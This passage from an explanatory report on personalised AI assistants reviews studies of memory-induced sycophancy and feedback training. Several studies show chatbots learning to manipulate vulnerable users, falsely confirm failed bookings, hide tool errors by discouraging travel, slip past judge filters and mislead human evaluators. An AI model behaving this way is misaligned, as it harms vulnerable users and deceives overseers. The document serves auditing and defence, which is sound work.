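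The notes did more damage than the full chat because they often left out the assistant's side of it. With Zep's notes, the model later gave the user's wrong answer in 24.8% of cases when the assistant had supported the user's moral belief, and in 15.7% when it had challenged the belief. With Mem0, which mostly records what the user says, the assistant's objections made almost no difference (42.1% against 43.7%), but the rate fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Presenting the notes as an ordinary conversation, without the usual instructions for using memories, cut the average rate from 31.2% to 20.0%.

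A note of this kind about the man with the dry chicken might read "believes chicken is done when the juices run clear". If it omits that the assistant told him to check for 165°F, a later reply may treat his belief as settled. Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of what both the user and the assistant had said reduced sycophantic answers to moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%, and slightly improved the model's score on a separate test of remembering facts about people. Bensal and colleagues expect such summaries to work less well as they accumulate and start to contradict one another.

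Notes can also improve answers. When the user's stored belief was correct, the model switched to the right answer on 38% to 43% of the science questions it had previously got wrong, and on most of the moral ones. The model followed the user's belief whether it was right or wrong, so whether notes help or harm a user depends on how well that user knows the subject.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, found larger losses of factual accuracy in three small models. Their test has 500 questions that need the user's history and 500 factual questions that don't. As they included more history, the models got fewer of the factual questions right. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 8.8% of them correctly when it retrieved passages from the user's past chats. The researchers then added a detector that removed the history's influence inside the model whenever it seemed likely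 to distort a fact. This raised the factual score to 80.8%, so the model had evidently learned most of the answers, but its score on personal questions fell from 35.6% to 25.6%. A version that intervened more gently scored 80.4% on facts and 34.8% on personal questions. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents its model from another firm usually can't use it.

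Sun, Zhan and colleagues also had small models play students who asked a larger model about facts they didn't know. The students learned less from personalised teachers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 10.5%. Human students have other sources and can doubt what they hear, so this is only weak evidence of what might happen to people.

Withholding memories can reduce sycophancy, but it also removes useful ones. In a test by Pulipaka and colleagues, a strict filter that passed on only memories closely resembling the request cut sycophantic failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures from 20% to 97% on requests that needed a memory. The second kind of failure could matter more to a cook with a peanut allergy, because the assistant might suggest a recipe without taking the allergy into account.

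### Five days of relationship advice

Tests on models can't show how people respond to a personalised agent. In *Tailored to you*, a randomised trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on topics such as setting boundaries and showing appreciation. One group's chatbot had no personal information, the second group's received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and the third group's received a description drawn from a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished. About 10% of those who started dropped out, at similar rates in each group.

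The table compares each personalised group with the group that had no personalisation. Each figure is an effect size, the difference between the two groups divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Outcome | Memory | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the chatbot knew them and tailored its replies | +0.67* | +0.79* |
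| Closeness to the chatbot, average over the five days | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted from the chatbot | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted from the chatbot | +0.17* | +0.10 |
| Readiness to follow its advice, first day | −0.35* | −0.41* |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | −0.23* | −0.16* |
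| Belief that seeking care from chatbots is acceptable | −0.16* | −0.03 |
| Regret about sharing information or decisions | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Finding the chatbot creepy | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Confidence in their own abilities | −0.09 | 0.00 |

People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it changed little else. It didn't make the chatbot seem more useful, competent, appropriate or likeable. Nor did it make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions, two of the harms the researchers were looking for. In all three groups, closeness, perceived competence and perceived usefulness rose from day to day. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated use, which is plausible. But every group used a chatbot and the topic changed daily, so the rise could also reflect the topics or filling in the same survey five times.

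People in the personalised groups were at first less willing to follow the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest they may have found it presumptuous for a chatbot to know so much so soon. This can't explain the memory group's result, because that group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. It did have the same instructions to personalise as the questionnaire group's chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may be responsible. The questionnaire group's shortfall had roughly halved by the fifth day.

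The memory group may also have revealed more about themselves. They averaged 3.34 personal disclosures per session, compared with 3.04 without personalisation, a difference just short of statistical significance. Disclosures also rose faster in this group, although its members didn't report more intimate conversations. If they were sharing more without noticing, they had less chance to decide whether they wanted to.

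The most encouraging result is that the questionnaire group did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. By the end of the week, the memory group and the group without personalisation had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts. The questionnaire group's advantage for experts was statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.29. That figure measures how much the groups' gap for experts differed from their gap for chatbots. The gap for experts alone was about 0.23 points on the rating scale. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, but nobody has tested this explanation.

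Several of the small differences could be due to chance. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons only for preregistered outcomes, which did not include readiness to follow advice, plausible suggestions or beliefs about what is acceptable. They also planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. They divided the effects on daily measures by a standard deviation that leaves out lasting differences between people, which makes those effects look larger than the usual calculation would.

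More importantly, the trial didn't record whether the advice was good. A personalised chatbot might have given people better suggestions, or flattered them more, without changing how useful they thought it was. The chatbots also used only what people had told them and were instructed not to guess anything else. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about carefully managed personalisation over a week, but very little information about its effects over years.

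### Ten preferences, 1,024 agents

A developer who tests only the default agent tests one of many versions that users could have. Ten two-option preferences, such as short or long answers and metric or American units, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 profiles. If users made each choice independently and were equally likely to pick either option, about one in a thousand would have the default. Even if 90% of users left each setting alone, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, would have it. Written notes make the number of versions practically unlimited.

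Testing all 1,024 profiles on 200 questions, with five replies to each question, would require just over a million replies, and the developer would have to repeat the exercise after each update. Six carefully chosen profiles are enough to include all four combinations of settings for every pair of preferences, so testing them could reveal a fault that depends on one or two settings.

A random sample helps find faults that depend on more settings. Suppose the cooking assistant drops its temperature warning only for people who chose five particular options. The fault affects 32 of the 1,024 profiles. A random sample of 100 profiles has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, though the assistant still has to make the mistake during the test. Developers should also sample from the profiles that people have, since a fault in a popular combination harms more users.

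### The same request under different profiles

A paired test gives the agent the same request several times and changes only the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment provides a good model, because it included someone else's profile and unrelated text as well as the user's own profile. Without those controls, a developer could blame personalisation for a change that any long prompt would cause. A test for the cooking assistant could work as follows:

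1. Before running anything, write down what each profile may change and what it must leave alone.
2. Send each request with no profile, with the user's profile and with a stranger's, and collect several replies each time to see how much they vary by chance.
3. Have a grader who can't see the profile list the substance of each reply, including temperatures, times, ingredients, warnings and whether each step is required or optional.
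4. Rate the tone separately, for example its length, warmth and formality.
5. Compare the two sets of results with what the developers wrote down at the start.

Recording whether a step is required matters because a reply can mention the right number and still undermine it. A check that only looks for "165" would pass "The official figure is 165°F, though confident cooks often stop sooner" just as it would pass a firm instruction to reach that temperature.

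For the request "How do I know when my roast chicken is done?", the developers might write down the following:

| Profile | Acceptable change | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Likes short answers | "165°F in the thickest part" and nothing more | No temperature |
| Complains about thermometer reminders | One brief reminder | No reminder, or an optional one |
| Believes clear juices mean the chicken is done | An explanation of why to check the temperature anyway | Agreement that the juices are enough |
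| Has a weak oven | A longer cooking time | A lower final temperature |

The developers also need requests whose answers should change with the user's profile, such as a request for satay from someone with a peanut allergy. Otherwise an assistant that ignored every profile would get full marks. *OP-Bench* (2026) suggests another useful case, where the user refers to something that isn't in the agent's memory. If a cook wrongly says "You told me last week that 150°F was fine", the assistant should say that it didn't. The benchmark distinguishes accepting a false memory like this from accepting false facts and from accepting exaggerated claims about values, and an assistant could pass one of these tests and fail the others.

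Pairing also makes the results easier to interpret, because each request serves as its own comparison. Suppose that adding a profile turns 12 correct answers out of 200 into wrong ones and 2 wrong answers into correct ones. If the profile made no difference, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. Developers should report both the number of new errors and the number of corrections, as they would for an update, since a net loss of ten correct answers could come from many more than ten new errors.

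### One standard or many

Personalisation can help because people have different needs. An agent with no memory can't know about a user's allergy unless told every time, and a user who forgets to mention it may get a dangerous recipe. A default can also unintentionally fail some users, as one version of ISABEL failed those who said "wanna". Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which users preferred models trained on their own preferences to models without personalisation. But an answer that users prefer isn't necessarily better, and participants in Akbulut and colleagues' own study found personalised advice no more useful.

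The argument for a common standard is that facts don't depend on who asks. When everyone gets the same answer, users can compare notes, outsiders can check it and developers can correct it once for everybody. Personalisation makes all three harder, and the users who most need correcting may be the least likely to be corrected, because the agent has stored their mistaken beliefs. The experiments on profiles and memory support this worry. They use invented users or a few dozen students, and often requests chosen to cause trouble, so they are much better evidence that the fault exists than of how common it is.

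When there is a correct answer, these arguments conflict less than they seem to. A common standard can require every recipe to be safe for the person who will eat the dish, while still allowing replies to differ. Some models became little or no more agreeable when they had a user profile, which suggests that developers can get much of the benefit of personalisation without giving up accuracy.

Personalisation is harder to judge on questions where reasonable people differ. Jain and colleagues asked two models to suggest a government policy on subjects such as immigration and healthcare, then had the students rate how closely each suggestion matched their own political views. Conversation history alone didn't improve the match on average, but when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its suggestions moved closer to them, by up to half a point on a four-point scale. A conservative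 and a liberal who ask the same question may therefore learn about different policies without knowing it. People will disagree about whether this makes the answers more relevant or creates an echo chamber, and accuracy scores can't settle that. The agent could at least tell users when their history has shaped an answer and offer to show them the answer it would give without that history.

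## Finding and limiting manipulation of susceptible users

Training on users' reactions can teach an agent which users reward bad behaviour. A user is gameable if an agent can get positive feedback from them by harmful means, such as flattery or a false report of success. The man with the dry chicken would be gameable if he gave five stars whenever the assistant approved of serving chicken at 150°F.

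In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbots learned to manipulate those users and behave properly with everyone else.

### Four simulated services

The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the current model talked with a new batch of users. Another language model played each user and scored each reply from 1 to 10 as that user would. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. The updated model then started the next round.

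| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Struggles with a habit such as gambling or overspending | Encourage the habit and leave out its harms |
| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, ignore the error, or cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Omit the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
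| Politics | Asks about a contested issue | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, users could not see the tool's error message, so they rated a false confirmation higher than the truth. For the same reason, Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked their agent when it failed. Williams and colleagues got similar results with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

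Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. The booking tool consistently failed, and users who took the risky action had a good experience, so they could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The experiment can show that training produces such behaviour under these conditions, but not how often it would happen in a real service.

### Two users in a hundred

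All users were gameable in those tests. This is especially implausible for therapy-like talk, since many people with a bad habit want help stopping. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user for this kind of talk. Gameable users gave high scores when the chatbot approved of the habit, and the others did not. The chatbot also read a short note about each user. Notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while notes on the others described people who made their own decisions.

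When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful habits in that group and gave the rest appropriate advice. In an example from Williams and colleagues, the same model encouraged one user and discouraged another who differed only in character traits.

The word "gullible" might have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of each kind of user. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In another version, there were no notes, and the users' messages held few clues about which group they belonged to. The model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two turns.

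When the opening messages were identical, the model could only learn about users from how they continued the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Because its targeting was imprecise, the model also harmed people whose own ratings would never have encouraged the behaviour.

A simple calculation explains why the reward favours targeting. Suppose a harmful reply gains *g* points with a gameable user and loses *l* points with anyone else, and let *q* be the probability that this user is gameable, given everything the model has read. The harmful reply earns more on average when

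q × g > (1 − q) × l.

If *g* and *l* are equal, *q* must exceed 50%. A model that knows only that 2% of users are gameable does best by behaving properly with everyone. But suppose some phrase is 100 times as common among gameable users. For a user who writes it,

q = (0.02 × 100) / (0.02 × 100 + 0.98) = 67%,

and the harmful reply now earns more. A low share of gameable users makes the behaviour rarer, but it doesn't remove the incentive to single them out.

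### Personalisation without a profile page

This is a form of personalisation. A developer could use the same training to produce a warmer tone for anxious users and a brisker one for experts, but couldn't tell from users' approval alone whether an adjustment helps them or exploits them.

Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a specific trigger appears in the input. Backdoors are usually deliberate, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback can spread false information through a model. In the therapy experiment, ordinary ratings, not an attack, turned a description of the user into the trigger.

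They expect the problem to get worse with user-specific adapters. They did not test this, but the reasoning is sound. A shared model has to distinguish gameable users from others, and its mistakes lower its ratings from the others. An adapter trained only on a gameable user's ratings gets no negative feedback from other users to discourage manipulation, so *q* is in effect 100%.

However, an add-on trained on one person's few ratings would change only slowly, and developers could delete it without affecting anyone else. The slow change offers less protection if developers fill in missing ratings, as COPE does, or learn from every follow-up message.

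Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will grade its reply. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

### Two remedies that disappointed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding two public safety datasets of good and bad replies to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations fell only a little, probably because the two kinds of training hardly conflict. A model can refuse the dangerous requests in a general safety dataset and still encourage one kind of user to gamble.

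They then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This seems more promising, since an outsider can easily see that a chatbot shouldn't encourage theft, whatever rating the user gave. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. A fourth version used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

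In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A traveller with a false confirmation finds out when they try to check in, but one who was talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking tool was broken.

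The judge missed this even though it could see the error message and had been told that users could not. Its instructions also gave hiding an error as an example of deception. In therapy-like talk and politics, the judge did remove most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained, presumably because they all leaned in the same direction.

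A more capable judge should do better, but recent models still often get this kind of judgement wrong. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise replies that used a customer's distress or other circumstances to push a product or decision. Models not specially trained for the task, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash, averaged at most 62% accuracy on balanced sets, where guessing would score 50%. Smaller classifiers trained on examples reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

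Even 79% accuracy would be too low for sorting ordinary conversations. Suppose 1.8% of conversations are manipulative, and a detector catches 79% of them while wrongly flagging 21% of the rest. It would flag about 22% of all conversations, and only about 6 in 100 of those would be manipulative. Developers could do without this many conversations in training, but they couldn't treat each flag as proof of harm.

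### Why standard tests saw nothing

Williams and colleagues used public tests to measure sycophancy and toxicity in their trained models. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions that include a hint that the user believes a wrong answer. In another, it comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution that the user claims to like or to have written. In the toxicity test, it completes unfinished sentences.

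Many of the test scores barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of users in therapy-like talk were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. The tests contain no descriptions of gullible users with a gambling habit, so they never triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the harm in therapy-like talk largely in place, so a developer who relied on them would have released the model with more confidence than before.

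The harmful behaviour also appeared in situations that weren't used in training. A model trained to give bad advice about risky actions also lied consistently about bookings, although it hadn't been trained on them. Tests built around a service's actual tasks would therefore have a reasonable chance of catching some of this behaviour.

Another possible check is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it replies. Williams and colleagues tried this with a model trained on users of whom 10% were gameable. The reasoning sometimes described a plan to deceive the user, which a monitor could catch, but far more often it presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may also not accurately reflect how the model arrived at its answer, so innocent-looking reasoning is little reassurance.

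Such targeting would also have been harder to notice than the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. Anyone who tried that chatbot could see the flattery, but a developer or journalist trying a model that manipulates only susceptible users would probably see its good behaviour.

### How many conversations to read

Suppose 2% of users are gameable and the agent manipulates them in 90% of their conversations. Assume also that all users talk to it equally often. The share of affected conversations is 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%. If an auditor reads 100 conversations chosen at random, the probability of finding no case is

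(1 − 0.018)¹⁰⁰ = 0.982¹⁰⁰ ≈ 16%.

On average the sample would contain 1.8 cases, and an auditor who found one or two might dismiss them as ordinary mistakes. The auditor would need to sample about 165 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

If the auditor instead reads ten conversations from ten gameable users, the chance of finding no case is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. About nine of the ten conversations would be affected, too many to attribute to chance.

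Both figures assume that the auditor recognises every case. If the manipulation is subtle and the auditor notices only half the cases, reading 100 random conversations would reveal nothing in about 40% of audits, while reading ten from the affected group would reveal nothing in about one audit in 400. Knowing which group is affected therefore helps the auditor far more than reading a larger random sample.

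### Finding the group in advance

Gameable users are hard to find because nobody labels them. A model can pick up any cue that correlates with approving ratings, including turns of phrase that no person would notice. An auditor might think to check conversations with people who are lonely, in debt or in distress, but would be unlikely to check conversations with people who like red. Gameability also depends on the subject, so a surgeon who is impossible to flatter about medicine may be easy to fool about a failed booking.

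User ratings can help find manipulation. If training has taught the agent to manipulate people because doing so earns their approval, manipulation should be more common in conversations with a thumbs-up. In an invented example, the agent manipulates gameable users in 1.8% of all conversations. Those users like half of these conversations, and people like 2% of all others. Manipulation then accounts for about 31% of liked conversations, and a random sample of ten liked conversations would include at least one case about 98% of the time. The method takes little effort, but it fails if manipulated users seldom press the button.

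Developers can also run the openings of logged conversations through the models from before and after an update, then read the pairs of replies that differ most. They don't need a theory about who is susceptible to do this. Outside auditors usually can't do it, because it requires access to real traffic and both models. Williams and colleagues likewise recommend inspecting conversations from the training data, since other test inputs may not contain the trigger.

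Where developers do suspect a particular group, they can use paired requests, as in tests of personal profiles. Jiang and colleagues paired messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They measured targeting as

(rise in exploitation when the customer discloses a vulnerability) − (rise when the customer says the opposite),

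where each rise compares an assistant that has a hidden sales goal with the same assistant without one. The subtraction removes any general increase in pushiness, leaving the part aimed at vulnerable customers.

Transcripts still show only what the agent tried to do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats attempts to manipulate separately from their success, using experiments with people in the US, UK and India on public policy, finance and health. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success. An agent that rarely tries to manipulate but usually succeeds could do more damage than one that tries often but clumsily.

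### Would real users give such feedback?

The most obvious objection to Williams and colleagues' experiment is that the users were simulated by a language model instructed to approve of harmful replies. The researchers decided which users were gameable and how strongly those users would reward bad behaviour, and the trained model then learned to earn the reward they had built in.

*PRISM-X* (2026) provides independent evidence that simulated users can be misleading. Its simulated users were more sycophantic than people and more eager for a relationship from the start. The models were more sycophantic than the people they talked to, but less sycophantic than the simulated users. The two kinds of user also influenced the models differently as conversations went on. It is therefore unwise to estimate real-world rates from Williams and colleagues' results.

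They reply that their main result needs only a small minority of users to give imperfect feedback, which is much more plausible than most users doing so. They add that repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and, in settings such as therapy, ethically questionable. They also cite an experiment with human evaluators.

In that experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements. Training used rewards meant to imitate human approval, and it barely improved the model's correctness.

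| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, public votes on chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only tasks that both versions got wrong. After training, the model supported wrong answers with better-chosen or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent at least as long on these answers as on the earlier ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often. The programming result comes from only ten students and is barely statistically significant.

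Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model, whose deception was an unintended result of training. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a detector tested on planted deception will also find the unintended kind.

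This answers part of the objection, because real people do approve of more wrong answers after a model has trained on signals like their approval. Williams and colleagues argue that Wen and colleagues' results are conservative, since evaluators are harder to exploit than users. That is plausible for targeting, but users can take longer than three minutes, and they eventually find out whether the flight exists. More importantly, Wen and colleagues' evaluators were not a vulnerable minority, and the model could not learn who they were. The study supports the claim that training can produce convincing errors, but the evidence for the 2% result still comes from simulations.

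### Newer models and real conversations

Jiang and colleagues tested 15 newer models for manipulation with a different cause, a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. Fourteen followed it, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. Across the nine open models, mentioning financial strain raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than saying the opposite did, and mentioning distress raised it by 6.7 points more. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

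The business's instruction caused this behaviour, so the study can't show that ratings would cause it. It does show that many recent models can already recognise and use a vulnerability, so training on approval would not have to teach them how. Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet people still rated the advisers as helpful.

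*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that repeated self-distillation can gradually make a model misaligned even when the training is benign, which raises the possibility that misalignment doesn't require gameable users. In one of its set-ups, simulated users only praised the replies and accepted refusals without objection. Because these users were also artificial, the finding is a reason for caution about frequent updates but doesn't confirm the 2% result.

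In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort the user's view of reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over their personal decisions. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the other problems were more common among more vulnerable users.

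In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the assumption in Williams and colleagues' simulation that some users reward replies that may be bad for them. Many of these users were seeking agreement, so the model didn't necessarily manipulate them into approving. The study also doesn't show that training on their ratings had any effect, including making Claude treat such users differently.

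Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take extremely harmful actions occurred on some of the few services publicly known to train on users' reactions, including Chai. This suggests that such training may contribute to the harm, but companion apps also attract lonely and distressed people, which could explain the pattern.

### Conversations to keep out of training

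Since judges miss subtle harm, developers should exclude some conversations because of their subject or the user's circumstances, before looking at the rating or the quality of the reply. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. A developer could therefore start by excluding the riskiest subjects and still keep a great deal of feedback.

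A reasonable list of exclusions would include:

- mental health, addiction and personal crises
- relationships and companionship, where Meta's training on hearts raised approval most
- medical decisions and serious money trouble
- conversations in which users treat the agent as an authority over their lives or say they can't manage without it.

When developers exclude a conversation, they have to exclude every signal from it. If they drop the star rating but still reward the agent when the user returns the next day, dependence on the agent will count as success. They also have to keep the conversation out of any personal add-on or stored summary that would be updated from it. Hiding the summary from the model isn't enough, because Williams and colleagues' model could identify gameable users without one.

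These exclusions would stop the agent from learning from users in the conversations where a bad reply can do the most harm, even though some of those users' complaints would be justified. With the users' permission, developers can ask trained annotators to review a sample of these conversations under written guidelines, and train the agent on the annotators' judgements. They can also read the complaints to find faults without using the complaints as rewards.

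Filters will miss some sensitive conversations, especially when users reveal little about themselves. If 2% of conversations come from gameable users and a filter removes 95% of those, about 0.1% of the remaining conversations will still come from gameable users. That reduction would help, but Williams and colleagues did not identify a share small enough to be safe. A filter by subject also would not have stopped the false booking reports, because booking a holiday is not a sensitive subject.

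### Results to check without asking the user

For tasks with a definite result, developers can take the reward from a record that the agent can't improve by sounding convincing.

| Task | What users may approve of | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | A confident confirmation | The reservation in the airline's or hotel's system |
| Shopping | A claim that a product has a required feature | The product's specification, and later returns |
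| Programming | Code that passes the user's quick test | Further tests that the agent hasn't seen |
| Cooking | Approval of a lower temperature | The official chart |

The check also has to cover what the agent leaves out. If a booking tool fails for 100 users, the agent should tell all 100. A developer who counts only false confirmations would miss an agent that hid the failure from 60 of them by talking them out of travelling. Counting how many users learned of the failure would catch both behaviours.

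When users' opinions matter, developers can wait to ask for them until users know the result. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on simulated ratings given straight after the conversation and another on simulated ratings given after the shopper learned whether the product met the requirement. They then tested the assistants on 200 people, who had to buy products with particular features.

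People first rated the assistant trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. After they learned what they had bought, their ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second. The purchases were imaginary and the results arrived within minutes, so this was easier than following up real customers. But an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have missed this large gap.

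This approach works when the result is clear and arrives reasonably soon. But developers can't look up whether someone was right to leave a partner or give up a job, so they shouldn't reward an agent for the user's approval of its advice on such decisions.
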